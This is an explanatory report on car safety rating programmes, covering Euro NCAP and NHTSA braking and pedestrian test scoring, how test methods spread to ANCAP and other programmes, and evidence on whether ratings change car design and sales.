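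### Euro NCAP: credit for slowing down

In many of its tests, Euro NCAP gives partial credit to a car that hits the target at reduced speed. The table below shows the scoring bands for a car approaching a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h. The last column, calculated from the speeds, gives the share of the car's original kinetic energy that remains at impact.

| Speed at impact | Colour | Credit | Energy left |
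|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | Green | 1.00 | None |
| Up to 10 km/h | Yellow | 0.75 | Up to 3% |
| Over 10, up to 20 km/h | Orange | 0.50 | Up to 11% |
| Over 20, up to 30 km/h | Brown | 0.25 | Up to 25% |
| Over 30 km/h | Red | 0 | Over 25% |

A car that slows to 30 km/h before hitting the motorcycle has lost three quarters of its kinetic energy but gets only a quarter of the credit. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to prevent even slow impacts. In tests where the car turns across someone's path, or crosses another vehicle's path at a junction, it gets no credit if it makes any contact.

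Each scenario is a grid of speeds and points of impact. In one, an adult walks out from the near side and can be hit at up to five points across the car's front, at six speeds, by day and by night. Euro NCAP can't test every cell in every scenario, so the manufacturer predicts a colour for each cell and Euro NCAP picks a few at random to test. Usually the laboratory tests three from the standard part of the grid and two from an extended part with more difficult positions or speeds. If the manufacturer claims some performance everywhere, that comes to about 130 runs per car.

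A run confirms the prediction if the impact speed is within 2 km/h of the predicted band. After a miss, the manufacturer may pay for two more runs, and the car must succeed in both. The penalty for a confirmed miss depends on where the prediction came from. If only one of three runs in the standard part agrees with the predictions, the car keeps a third of its score for that part when the manufacturer derived them from simulations that Euro NCAP accepts, but none of it when the manufacturer simply asserted them.

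These frontal scenarios are worth 60 of the 100 points in the Crash Avoidance stage, with 40 for those involving cars and motorcycles and 20 for those involving pedestrians and cyclists. The stage also covers lane support and low-speed collisions, including a car door opened into a cyclist's path. Euro NCAP now rewards cars that detect when a driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake.

### NHTSA: no contact at all

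NHTSA gives no partial credit. A car that touches the target at walking pace fails, just like one that doesn't brake. The 2024 decision added pedestrian braking, lane keeping assist and two blind-spot systems to the programme and made the existing braking tests harder. It was meant to apply from 2026 models, but NHTSA has postponed it by a year. Each system has its own list of runs:

| System | Runs | Car's speed | To pass |
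|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a car ahead, driver passive | 19 | 40–80 km/h | No contact |
| Extra braking when the driver brakes | 17 | 50–100 km/h | No contact |
| Pedestrian braking, daylight | 36 | 10–60 km/h | No contact |
| Pedestrian braking, darkness | 34 | 10–60 km/h | No contact |
| Blind spot warning | 20 | 72 km/h | Timely warning |
| Blind spot intervention | 12 | 72 km/h | No contact, no needless action |
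| Lane departure warning and lane keeping assist | 50 | 72 km/h | At most 0.3 m over the line |

A car that passes every test completes 188 runs, one per test condition. In the braking tests, NHTSA starts at the lowest speed, works upwards and stops the assessment at the first contact. The car also has to warn the driver by sight and sound before it brakes.

In its lane test, NHTSA checks whether systems react too early as well as too late. The car drifts towards a painted line or a row of raised markers, moving sideways at 0.2 to 0.6 metres per second. It fails if it warns or steers while it is still more than 0.75 metres inside the line, or if it has not done both before it is 0.3 metres beyond. At the fastest drift, the car moves between these two limits in 1.75 seconds. In 20 of the 50 runs, the lane also has a line on the other side, to test whether the correction sends the car out that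 way.

The blind-spot tests include a similar check. In eight of the 12 intervention runs, the car moves towards a lane where the soft target is driving, and the system must prevent contact. In the other four, the system must not steer or brake. The braking tests for a car ahead include one harmless situation at 80 km/h for each system. With a passive driver, the car fails if it brakes at 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) or more.

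For now, the check marks for these systems don't affect the stars. NHTSA plans to turn the results into a crash-avoidance rating, and then to include that rating in the overall stars.

### Reversing into a child

NHTSA proposed on 28 May 2026 to add rear automatic braking, which stops a reversing car before it hits someone. Children under five account for nearly a third of deaths in reversing accidents, according to the agency's data, and about four in five of those children are one or two years old. In the proposed test, the car would reverse towards a dummy of a two-year-old as well as an adult dummy.

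PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Eyes Pedestrian Braking Scores for New Cars* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks regulation, lists reversing speeds of 4 and 8 km/h and 20 test conditions with standing and moving dummies. The car would have to sound a warning before it brakes and avoid all contact. It would also have to keep the brakes on until the dummy is out of the way or the driver deliberately overrides them, and switch the system back on each time the car starts. Each condition would get one trial, and a car would have to pass all 20 to earn its check mark.

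Consumer Reports (2026), an American non-profit that tests products, supports the proposal but objects to this way of scoring. A car that avoids the dummy in 19 conditions and touches it in one gets the same result as a car that fails all 20. With only one trial per condition, a fluke could decide the outcome. Consumer Reports suggests running several trials per condition and passing a car that succeeds in most of them.

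The size of the problem is easy to estimate. Suppose a car has a 99 percent chance of success in every condition, and the trials are independent. Its chance of passing all 20 is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so almost one in five such cars would go without the check mark. If NHTSA ran three trials per condition and required two successes, fewer than one in a hundred would. But a much weaker car, with an 80 percent chance in each condition, would also benefit. Its chance of passing would rise from about 1 percent to 11 percent. In reality, failures probably cluster in the difficult conditions, so these figures only indicate the direction. More trials protect good cars from bad luck, but they take more track time and make the requirement itself easier unless NHTSA also raises the share of successes it demands.

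Consumer Reports also criticises the choice of conditions. In NHTSA's own research, some models avoided a moving dummy as little as 6 percent of the time when it came from the near side and lined up with only the outer quarter of the car. The proposal omits this case and defers tests in the dark, although people often reverse out of unlit driveways. NHTSA also intends to stop testing after the first failure. Consumer Reports would prefer that it run all the tests, so that manufacturers and researchers could see where a system is weak.

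### Watching the driver

A car can also prevent crashes by keeping its driver attentive, which Euro NCAP rates in its Safe Driving stage. To get the highest ratings, cars need a system that continuously tracks the driver's eyes and head. They score higher if they recognise signs of alcohol or drugs, or come to a safe halt when the driver stops responding. Euro NCAP also checks where the essential controls are, how easy they are to use, and whether common functions have physical buttons, which consumer feedback suggests are less distracting.

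The speed-limit display is tested on public roads, where the car has to cope with whatever signs it finds, rather than on a test track, where engineers choose the signs. European law already requires new types of car to have intelligent speed assistance, which tells the driver the limit and helps them keep to it. But the system is of little use if it misreads the signs, as ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), from a European road-safety group, points out in welcoming the road tests.

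Euro NCAP also connects driver monitoring to the braking tests. A warning that saves a distracted driver can irritate one who has already seen the hazard, so the manufacturer may let the car warn or brake later when the driver is attentive. For some glancing impacts at the edge of the car, it may suppress the reaction entirely. If the driver looks away, the car must perform as the manufacturer predicted. If the monitoring fails or someone turns it off, the car must return to its normal sensitivity within a second. To check the predictions, the laboratory either uses a test driver whom the car classes as distracted or covers the sensor.

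Driver monitoring is further off in the United States. NHTSA's 2024 roadmap scheduled it to enter the programme at the end of 2031. A revised plan would start with drowsiness monitoring in 2036 models, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests*.

### Why these ratings are harder to keep valid

The structure that protects people in a crash stays much the same for the life of a car. Emergency braking depends on software, which the manufacturer can change after the sale, often without a workshop visit. An update may improve the braking or make it worse, or it may fix a false alarm but cause the system to miss a real hazard. Euro NCAP tests a new car as the laboratory receives it, after at most 100 km of driving to calibrate the sensors, so the result applies to the software installed that day. More random runs on the same car would not show how it brakes after an update. For that, a programme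 would have to test the car again, or at least find out what had changed.

Drivers can also change the system by turning it off. Euro NCAP awards points for AEB only if it comes back on for every journey and takes more than a single quick push of a button to switch off. NHTSA's proposal for rear braking has a similar rule. These rules help when drivers forget to turn a system back on, but a driver who finds it annoying enough will still switch it off for every journey. The allowance for attentive drivers is one response to this problem. Euro NCAP also now drives cars in ordinary traffic to see whether their assistance systems are intrusive, and it scores lane support partly on how smoothly it works. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to study which kinds of warning get a driver's attention without making people turn the system off.

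Test scenarios cannot cover everything that happens on the road. This matters less for crash tests, because a strong passenger compartment helps in many crashes nobody tested, than for braking systems, which may react to a pedestrian at noon and miss the same pedestrian in the rain. Euro NCAP therefore adds "robustness layers", which are variations on the standard scenarios. The laboratory may turn the target by 20 degrees or change its speed slightly. It may also let a human take over the steering four seconds before the expected impact, after telling them to drive in a relaxed way and not to watch the target. For rain, fog, sun glare and targets with an unusual appearance, the laboratory runs no test, and the manufacturer submits data from real driving.

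These variations earn few points. The standard part of each grid accounts for 80 percent of the points for frontal collisions, the extended part for 10 percent and the robustness layers for 10 percent. When the car approaches a stationary car from behind, eight layers share 0.15 points. Bad weather is one of the eight, so a manufacturer whose system still works in rain and fog gains less than two hundredths of a point out of 100. If a car fails a run with one of the layers the laboratory tests, the laboratory repeats the run without that layer, so the failure does not lower the standard score. Manufacturers can therefore attempt the variations at little risk, but they also lose few points if they ignore them.

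NHTSA mostly deals with gaps by gradually adding tests. Its 2024 decision covers pedestrians and other cars but not cyclists or motorcyclists, while Euro NCAP already covers both. In its roadmap, NHTSA planned to add tests of braking for cyclists and motorcyclists travelling in the same direction as the car in late 2027, and tests of braking at junctions in 2031.

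## How test methods spread between programmes

Because the programmes publish their protocols, NHTSA could copy Euro NCAP's braking tests for cyclists and motorcyclists. Programmes vary widely in how much they copy from each other. Australia and New Zealand have adopted almost the whole European system, while the United States took one European pedestrian test and made nine changes to it.

### Australia and New Zealand: the whole system

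ANCAP began in 1993 with a single test, a frontal crash at 56 km/h. In 1999 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Euro NCAP to align protocols and results, and started using the European protocol. For a long time it also kept some rules of its own. From January 2015 it carried over many European results without applying its own testing policies, according to CarAdvice's *ANCAP will adopt Euro NCAP protocols in-full from 2018*. Euro NCAP was then stricter than ANCAP on automatic emergency braking.

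Euro NCAP and ANCAP have used practically the same protocols since 2018. But two laboratories can interpret a protocol differently, so in April 2018 a senior Euro NCAP inspector spent a week at the crash laboratories in Sydney and Melbourne. ANCAP (2018) described the visit as part of a reciprocal exchange of test data, and said the two bodies now shared policies and assessment processes as well as tests. They renewed their memorandum on 22 November 2023, when both boards agreed to stay aligned (Euro NCAP, 2023).

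ANCAP, the Australian programme, bases most of its ratings on Euro NCAP's tests. Of the 27 ratings ANCAP had published by that point in 2023, 25 did so, according to CarAdvice's *ANCAP crash-testing body turns 30, renews ties with its European counterpart*. ANCAP's own crash tests are mainly of cars that aren't sold in Europe. The two bodies developed the current criteria together, and ANCAP (2025) uses the four stages, from safe driving to post-crash care, that Euro NCAP introduced for 2026.

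The remaining local differences are small. For example, Australian law has its own requirements for child-seat anchor points. ANCAP's *Vehicle Selection Specification Testing Retesting Protocol* requires laboratories to adapt the European layouts to right-hand drive and includes a section on vehicles sold as a cab on a bare frame. ANCAP also skipped two versions of this document.

Even when two programmes use the same test method, a rating borrowed from one may not apply to the car sold in the other's market. Euro NCAP warns that its ratings apply only to the specifications sold in Europe, even if a car has the same name elsewhere. For example, ANCAP confirmed five stars for the hybrid Honda Civic, in line with the European rating. But according to Autofile's *ANCAP flags safety concerns*, the petrol versions, which Honda doesn't sell in Europe, lack several of the hybrid's safety features,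 including the centre airbag that keeps the heads of the two people in front from colliding.

Moving the steering wheel to the other side can also affect a car's crash test results. Kia's Carnival people carrier had scored well as a left-hand-drive car, and its Australian result surprised the company. Carsales, an Australian car site, cited the case when it questioned whether ANCAP should rely so often on tests of left-hand-drive cars.

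### The United States: one European test

Between 2001 and 2021, yearly deaths among American car occupants fell by 18 percent, while pedestrian deaths rose by 51 percent to 7,388. NHTSA's star ratings covered only the safety of people inside the car. In 2021, Congress required the agency to add information about how well cars protect people outside them. In November 2024, the agency adopted most of Euro NCAP's method for measuring how badly the front of a car injures a pedestrian (NHTSA, 2024).

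The test simulates a car hitting a pedestrian from the side at 40 km/h as the pedestrian crosses the street. The laboratory launches separate dummy body parts, rather than a whole dummy, at a stationary car.

To choose the points of impact, technicians hold one end of a flexible tape on the ground below the bumper and wrap the rest up over the front of the car. The distance along the tape roughly shows where a pedestrian's head would land, and a taller person's head lands further back. They mark a grid of points 100 mm apart on the bonnet, the windscreen and the parts around them, and a car may have 200 such points. A headform with the weight of a child's head hits the points between 1,000 mm and 1,500 or 1,700 mm, depending on where the bonnet ends, and an adult headform hits those from there to 2,100 mm.

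Each head impact earns credit according to the Head Injury Criterion:

| Head Injury Criterion | Credit |
|---|---|
| Under 650 | 1.00 |
| 650 to under 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 to under 1,350 | 0.50 |
| 1,350 to under 1,700 | 0.25 |
| 1,700 or more | 0 |

The upper legform represents the thigh and hip. It strikes the car 775 mm along the tape at 20 to 33 km/h, depending on the shape of the car's front. The impact earns full credit if the force is at most 5,000 newtons and the bending moment is at most 285 newton metres. It earns none if the force reaches 6,000 newtons or the bending moment reaches 350 newton metres. Credit falls linearly between these limits, and the worst reading determines the score.

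The lower legform, called the FlexPLI, has a flexible shinbone and a knee with ligaments. It hits the bumper at 40 km/h. Half of the car's credit in this test depends on how far the shin bends and half on how far the ligament on the inner side of the knee stretches. The car gets full credit for the ligament half at 19 mm of stretch and none at 22 mm. If a cruciate ligament stretches by more than 10 mm, the car loses at least the ligament half.

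NHTSA averages the credit for each body part and weights the averages:

score = 18 × head + 9 × upper leg + 9 × lower leg

The maximum is 36 points and the pass mark is 21.6, or 60 percent. A car that averages 0.65 for the head, 0.50 for the upper leg and 0.60 for the lower leg gets 11.7 + 4.5 + 5.4 = 21.6 points and just passes.

### What NHTSA changed

The weights in this formula moved towards Europe while NHTSA was deciding, and Europe's moved as well:

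| Points for | Euro NCAP, 2018 | NHTSA's proposal, 2023 | Euro NCAP, 2023 | NHTSA's decision, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 24 | 13.5 | 18 | 18 |
| Upper leg and pelvis | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Lower leg | 6 | 13.5 | 9 | 9 |

NHTSA based its proposed weights on how often American pedestrians suffer serious injuries to each part of the body. Most commenters on the weights objected that head injuries are more likely to kill. The agency agreed and changed the weights, noting that the new ones were also closer to Euro NCAP's.

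The shift helped with a largely American problem. The FlexPLI has no upper body, so if the lower edge of the bumper is more than 500 mm above the ground, as on some pickups, the impact can push the leg downwards with little bending, and the readings look much too good. NHTSA therefore gives no points where the bumper is this high. Under the proposed weights, a truck with a high bumper all the way across could have earned at most 22.5 points and would have needed 96 percent of them to pass. Honda warned that manufacturers would give up on pedestrian protection for these vehicles. Under the final weights, such a truck can earn up to 27 points and needs 80 percent of them.

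NHTSA also departed from Euro NCAP's method of finding the bumper corners, which had a loophole. Euro NCAP locates the corners with a vertical plane set at 60 degrees to the car's centreline, and tests the area between them. Some manufacturers had moulded small "touch points" into the lower part of the bumper cover so that the plane met the car nearer the middle. NHTSA found designs in which this method reduced the tested area to as little as 40 percent of the car's width, so it chose the corner gauge from the UN pedestrian regulation. Like Euro NCAP, NHTSA widens the test area if the stiff beam behind the cover extends further than the corners.

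NHTSA based its pedestrian test procedure on a Euro NCAP protocol from October 2018, which Euro NCAP had replaced in 2023. The newer version uses a better test leg, the aPLI, whose added mass imitates the upper body, and tests points up to 2,500 mm along the tape, which helps protect cyclists. IIHS commented that "it seems illogical to choose an outdated set of protocols to assess future vehicles." NHTSA answered that it hadn't finished evaluating the aPLI and that waiting for it would delay the whole programme. It plans to consider the new leg for 2030 models. NHTSA also kept the pass mark at 60 percent after Euro NCAP had raised its requirement for a five-star pedestrian score to 70 percent.

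Manufacturers, including Ford, General Motors, Honda, Hyundai, Tesla and Volkswagen, urged NHTSA to follow Europe as closely as possible. They cited harmonization to support the 40 km/h test speed, which many advocacy groups wanted to raise. But Honda, Hyundai's American technical centre and the main manufacturers' association preferred NHTSA's shorter limit on the test area to Euro NCAP's stricter 2,500 mm. They argued that emergency braking lowers the impact speed and so keeps heads from landing that far back.

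NHTSA kept both the speed and the shorter limit. It conceded that fatal pedestrian crashes happen at 70 km/h on average, but most collisions with pedestrians happen at 40 km/h or less. At higher speeds, the pedestrian's head more often passes over the bonnet and windscreen, where this kind of test can't measure anything.

The first results came out on 18 September 2026, after a one-year postponement of the new tests. NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety Test Results for 2027 Vehicle Models* reports that 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the criteria. Each model's page shows whether it passed, failed, has a rating pending, or had nothing submitted by its manufacturer. NHTSA announced no totals for the other three groups, so a pass rate can't be calculated from the 102. Manufacturers decide whether to submit a model, and they have little reason to submit one they expect to fail.

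### Congresses, laboratories and working groups

Methods also spread because the same people and institutions work for several programmes. Jessica Truong, who heads the Towards Zero Foundation, the British charity behind Global NCAP, reports in *Significance of NCAPs across regions* that the world's programmes released 633 results in 2023. Global NCAP brings these programmes together at congresses. At the 2025 congress in Shanghai, they signed Global NCAP's *Shanghai Declaration*, which commits them to strengthening and aligning their protocols, keeping consumer information independent and clear, sharing data and research, and helping governments improve their rules.

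The declaration specifies no test speed, dummy or deadline, and nobody can enforce it. Strengthening tests can also conflict with aligning them, because a programme that makes a test harder before the others do is, for a while, less aligned with them.

Shared texts and laboratories probably do more to spread test methods. Global NCAP bases its 2025 protocol for adult occupants on Euro NCAP's original, which it acknowledges as Euro NCAP's intellectual property. According to Euro NCAP's list of approved laboratories (2026), three Chinese laboratories, CAERI, CATARC and SMVIC, may run its full-scale crash tests under the supervision of a European laboratory, but not its braking or driver-monitoring tests. CATARC also runs C-NCAP, so its engineers work with both the Chinese and the European protocols.

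Groups that include manufacturers and their suppliers do much of the technical work. Before Euro NCAP began rating emergency braking in 2014, several groups had worked out how to test it. The German motoring club ADAC developed an inflatable target car with help from the suppliers Continental and Bosch. Insurers' research centres, led by Thatcham Research in Britain, designed their own braking test, whose low-speed version resembles the one IIHS uses. In the United States, NHTSA had worked with the car industry on crash avoidance since the mid-1990s. The programmes now share soft targets, which continues this kind of cooperation.

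The pedestrian test also combines tools from several sources. The upper legform comes from Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, the FlexPLI comes from Japan, and the headforms that Euro NCAP adopted are named after ACEA, the European manufacturers' association. Some cars have a bonnet that pops up to cushion the impact when sensors in the bumper detect a pedestrian. A UN working group compared two legforms for checking those sensors and preferred the lighter one, which is harder to detect and better represents a child. Euro NCAP already used it, and NHTSA adopted it too.

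Industry engineers know which tests a laboratory can repeat reliably, but they also have an interest in the outcome, and it is hard to separate their expertise from that interest. On tall vehicles, part of the bumper or grille can catch the edge of the upper legform, so that the sensors record far too little force. NHTSA saw this on a 2015 Ford F-150 and proposed letting laboratories move the point of impact by up to 50 mm. Nine parties responded, seven of them manufacturers or groups representing them, and nearly all opposed the idea because different laboratories would choose different points. NHTSA agreed that it needed an objective rule first and dropped the proposal, so the misleading readings still count for now.

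### How alike the crash tests are

The tests of the three most influential programmes now compare as follows. ANCAP follows the European column.

| Test | Euro NCAP, 2026 | NHTSA | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width frontal | 35 km/h, deformable barrier; small woman driving, average man beside her | 56 km/h, rigid wall; average man driving, small woman beside him | None |
| Overlap frontal | Car and moving barrier (MPDB) at 50 km/h each; average man driving, small woman beside him, two children behind | None | 64 km/h into a fixed barrier, with 40% and with 25% of the width; average man driving |
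| Side barrier | 60 km/h; average man driving, two children behind | 62 km/h, barrier moving at an angle; average man driving, small woman behind | 60 km/h, barrier shaped like the front of an SUV; small women driving and behind |
| Side pole | 32 km/h; average man driving | 32 km/h; small woman driving | None |

Programmes use different crash-test dummies to represent the average man. In frontal crashes, Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection* (2026) specifies the newer THOR, while NHTSA and IIHS use the Hybrid III. In side crashes, Euro NCAP uses the WorldSID.

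For five other programmes, MarkLines' *NCAP (New Car Assessment Program) Overview and Activities (1)*, from a market-research service for the car industry, gives these speeds in km/h:

| Programme, November 2022 | Full-width frontal | Overlap frontal, fixed barrier | Side barrier | Side pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan NCAP | 55 | 64 | 55 | None |
| Korean NCAP | 56 | 64 | 55 | 32 |
| C-NCAP (China) | 50 | 64 | 50 | None |
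| Latin NCAP | None | 64 | 50 | 29 |
| ASEAN NCAP | None | 64 | 50 | None |

These figures are nearly four years old, and the programmes revise their protocols every few years, so some will have changed. The Chinese row was probably out of date even then, because C-NCAP's 2021 protocol had replaced the 64 km/h crash with a moving-barrier test.

The 64 km/h overlap test has spread furthest. IIHS and Euro NCAP began with it in the 1990s. By December 2017, eight of the nine programmes in MarkLines' *NCAP (New Car Assessment Program) Overview and Trends* ran it, all except NHTSA. The test also reached countries whose laws require no crash test. Of the eleven South-East Asian countries that Truong lists, only Malaysia applied the UN rules on frontal and side impact, yet ASEAN NCAP publishes ratings for buyers across the region.

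In 2020 Euro NCAP replaced the fixed-barrier test it had helped to spread with one that uses a moving barrier, the MPDB. By November 2022, MarkLines listed the moving barrier only for Euro NCAP and ANCAP, while most other programmes still used the 64 km/h crash. Under informal harmonization, programmes have no common date for starting a new test, so their methods agree most when a test is old and less when the leading programme improves it.

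The new barrier also makes copying harder, because the severity of the crash depends on the car's weight. Car and trolley approach each other at 100 km/h. If they crumple together and move on as one, a car with a mass of m kilograms changes speed by roughly

Δv = 100 × 1,400 / (1,400 + m)

since the trolley weighs 1,400 kg. A small car of 1,100 kg changes speed by about 56 km/h and a car of 1,800 kg by about 44. Real overlap crashes also spin the vehicles, so these numbers are only approximate. But a programme that copies the trolley also copies a European estimate of what the oncoming car weighs, and it may not suit a country of small hatchbacks or one of large pickups.

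Full-width crash tests spread in the other direction. NHTSA had always run one. Euro NCAP, which started with the overlap crash, had added a full-width test by 2017, and ANCAP had added one by 2022.

### Why differences remain

Some differences reflect what people drive. NHTSA said that several of its departures from the European pedestrian test were due to American vehicles being larger and having higher bumpers, and it is studying how such vehicles hit cyclists before it extends the test area. SUVs and pickups roll over more easily and sold very well in North America, so rollover ratings remain largely confined to that region, with Korea as an exception. In South-East Asia, where many people ride motorcycles, ASEAN NCAP prioritized blind-spot detection, which helps drivers notice a rider beside them.

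The dummies in these crash tests wear belts, so the results mean little for someone who doesn't. Euro NCAP began awarding points for seat-belt reminders in 2003, when accident data showed that unbelted people made up a growing share of those killed and seriously hurt. A later study in six European countries found that about 80 percent of drivers who went unbelted in cars without a reminder buckled up in cars with a loud and persistent one. Programmes in Australia, Asia and Latin America adopted the idea but not always the same criteria. Japan's programme, for instance, gives extra points if the rear-seat reminder sounds for at least 30 seconds.

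Programmes are slow to change crash-test dummies because they have to know what a new dummy's readings mean before they can score them, and because buying dummies and retraining laboratories costs money. NHTSA announced in 2015 that it would use the THOR dummy in a new frontal test, but its star ratings still use the Hybrid III. Euro NCAP began using the THOR in its ratings in 2020.

Budgets affect the method in other ways. Euro NCAP's laboratories carry out the pedestrian leg tests themselves, and manufacturers predict only the head results. NHTSA can't afford to test every model and doesn't have enough contracted laboratories, so it asks manufacturers for all the data, including the leg results, and verifies a selection of cars. It also doesn't accept gaps in the predictions, whereas Euro NCAP lets manufacturers mark some points on the bonnet as unpredictable and tests those itself.

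National control is a further obstacle. NHTSA has adopted Euro NCAP's documents as a starting point but will maintain its own versions, so European updates won't automatically apply in the United States. NHTSA also has to consider other American rules. Hyundai's technical centre and Honda were concerned that the federal bumper standard, which limits damage in minor collisions, conflicts with designs that are gentle on a pedestrian's leg. NHTSA replied that a 2016 hatchback it had tested met the standard and still earned 4.41 of 6 points for the lower leg.

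### The idea of a World NCAP

Some people inside the programmes wanted to go further than copying each other's methods. *Global NCAP Harmonisation* (Seeck, Coxon and Wani, 2002) proposed a "World NCAP", a single, globally recognised process for assessing how well cars protect people in crashes. Seeck, Coxon and Wani came from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, ANCAP and the Japanese organisation for automotive safety. They compared the procedures in North America, Europe, Australia and Japan and set out requirements for common test conditions, injury criteria and scoring. They thought the first steps had already been taken, because Australia used the European protocol and Japan had reviewed other programmes' methods when it designed its overall rating.

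No such programme exists. Global NCAP, founded nine years later, doesn't replace the regional programmes' protocols with its own.

Manufacturers that sell worldwide bear the cost of differences between the programmes' tests. MarkLines' *NCAP (New Car Assessment Program) Overview and Trends (1)*, published in 2020, reports that the number of vehicles a manufacturer has to test for all the programmes was growing rapidly because they use different crash types, speeds and dummy settings. A common test would free some of the money spent on testing for engineering.

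The usual defence of varied tests is that they make cars less specialized. If every programme crashed cars in the same way at the same speed, manufacturers could tune the structure, belts and airbags to that one crash. Ellway and colleagues give a similar reason for Euro NCAP's wider range of crash speeds and body sizes. The bumper test also supports this argument. A design that shrank the European test area wouldn't necessarily shrink the American one, but it would have shrunk both if NHTSA had copied Euro NCAP's method exactly.

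The reply is convincing only where the tests differ substantially, as full-width and overlap crashes do. A side barrier at 60 km/h carries 44 percent more energy than the same barrier at 50. But Japan listed its full-width crash at 55 km/h and Korea at 56, a difference in energy of less than 4 percent. That difference is too small to reveal a new weakness in a car, yet a manufacturer that sells in both countries still has to prepare for two tests.

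## Why manufacturers build beyond the legal minimum

Manufacturers prepare for tests they could legally ignore, and the usual explanation is commercial. A programme publishes a bad result, the press reports it, and some buyers, company fleets and insurers avoid the car. Rivals with better results advertise them. The manufacturer then sets its engineers a target star rating for the next model.

Any of these steps can fail. Buyers may never hear of the result or may care more about price, and a manufacturer may find it easier to attack the test than to change the car. A new car also takes years to develop, so one released a few months after a test first appeared is not evidence that manufacturers design cars in response to that test.

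### Detroit and The Car Book

In 1980, a Ford vice president told Jack Gillis, an NHTSA employee, that safety doesn't sell, according to *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*, an article in the magazine Motherboard. Executives at other companies had told him the same thing. Ford had once tried to market its cars as the safest on the road. When that failed, the company concluded that buyers claim to care about safety but forget about it in the showroom.

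Gillis ran his own focus groups and found that buyers did ignore safety when they chose a car, as Ford had claimed, but only because they believed that the government kept unsafe cars off the market and that all cars were about equally safe. Both beliefs were wrong. Meanwhile, NHTSA was receiving about 200,000 letters a year from people who wanted safety information.

Gillis turned the results of the 35 mph crashes into *The Car Book*, which marked each tested car as a pass or a fail. Most cars failed, and hundreds of thousands of Americans requested a copy of the book. After Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, his head of NHTSA stopped the book, though the agency kept running the crash tests. The results were still public, but buyers had to go looking for them. Gillis collected them in his free time, left the agency and published the book himself.

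The account of how the manufacturers reacted also comes mainly from Gillis, in Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019). The American companies called the tests inaccurate and misleading and spent millions trying to end the programme, even though it favoured them. American cars had the best results at first, just when Japanese competition was hurting their makers. The Japanese manufacturers redesigned their cars and turned their poor results into some of the best. Gillis guesses that they spent less on this than the American companies spent on their campaign.

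He helped to create the programme and has published *The Car Book* ever since, so he isn't a neutral witness. He names no models and gives no figures for what either side spent. But his account fits what happened later, when the American companies began to advertise safety themselves. Chrysler's Lee Iacocca did so in full-page advertisements under the line "You can teach an old dog new tricks."

### From the Rover 100 to the Laguna

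Euro NCAP's first results, in February 1997, covered seven small hatchbacks. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars out of a possible four. The Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Opel Corsa and Renault Clio got two, and the Rover 100, which sold very well in Britain, got one.

What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* reports that the front of the Rover's cabin caved in, and that the steering column cover and then the ignition switch smashed into the driver dummy's leg. The car had a driver's airbag, but the dummy's head missed it and hit the pillar beside the windscreen. Rover soon withdrew the car from sale because, according to What Car?, the result had put off so many people. But the design dated back to the 1980 Austin Metro, so Rover would have had to replace it before long anyway.

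Manufacturers attacked Euro NCAP's tests and claimed that no car could earn four stars. Five months later, Volvo's S40 did, according to Global NCAP. This doesn't show that the ratings had already improved any car, because Volvo must have settled the S40's structure well before Euro NCAP published anything.

The Renault Laguna is better evidence. It came out four years after the first results, long enough to develop a car with the tests in mind. In June 2001 it became the first car to get five stars, a level that hadn't existed in 1997. What Car? credits its curtain airbags, which unfolded along the side windows to protect the head in a side impact, and its load limiters, which let the seat belts give a little once the force on the chest became too high. Renault then used the stars in advertisements.

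Some people again considered the five-star requirements too severe, this time for superminis, until Renault's Modus met them in November 2004. By 2007, according to the European Commission, manufacturers increasingly treated five stars as the goal for every new model. In a speech marking Euro NCAP's tenth anniversary, Fiat's chief executive praised it for changing consumers' behaviour. The speech isn't proof that it did, but the industry had been openly hostile ten years earlier. Twenty years after the first results, nine out of ten new cars sold in Europe were models with a Euro NCAP rating.

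### Do good ratings sell cars?

IIHS tried to find out from dealers. In May 2013, it published the results of small SUVs in its new small overlap test, the frontal crash with 25 percent of the car's width. The Subaru Forester won the institute's higher award, while the Jeep Patriot got the lowest grade. Cicchino (2013), in *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, reports what managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships said one to two months later:

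| After the results came out | Subaru | Jeep |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers who saw more interest in the model | 75% | 12% |
| Dealers whose customers mentioned the maker's recent crash tests | 77% | 12% |
| Sales of the model, week after against week before | +14% | −2% |
| Sales of all the maker's models, same weeks | +11% | +1% |

These figures cover a single week and only the dealers who gave sales numbers. The institute that issued the ratings also ran the survey. Sales of the Forester rose only three percentage points more than Subaru's overall sales. Either the good result helped the entire brand, or something else was bringing customers to Subaru that week. The Patriot's bad result barely hurt its sales, perhaps because dealers advertise good ratings and don't mention poor ones.

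Sales statistics cover more cars over a longer time. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, modelled how American buyers chose among new cars from 2013 to 2017, given each car's price, size, fuel consumption, power and safety award. Buyers preferred cars with IIHS's Top Safety Pick award, and the effect was clearly distinguishable from chance. But award-winning cars may also be better in ways that such data don't capture, and buyers may have chosen them for those reasons.

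Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, dealt with this problem by using the yearly changes in IIHS's award criteria. A car graded "acceptable" in the driver-side small overlap test could win the award for 2015. IIHS required a "good" for 2016, so the same car with the same grade lost it. They compared sales of cars with the same test grades but different awards, using registrations of over five million new cars in Texas between 2014 and 2019.

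They estimate that the award raises a model's sales by 11 percent, which would lift a typical model's market share from 0.60 to about 0.66 percent. The standard error is half as large as the estimate, so the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 25 percent. As a check, they applied the award conditions of earlier years to the same cars and found no significant effect on sales, as expected, since IIHS hadn't given those awards. The 11 percent also includes the effect of any promotion of the award by dealers and manufacturers.

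The draft paper gives inconsistent results for NHTSA's five-star rating. The increase is 12 to 14 percent and statistically significant in its table, but 8 to 9 percent and not significant in its text. A good American rating probably increases car sales, but nobody knows precisely by how much.

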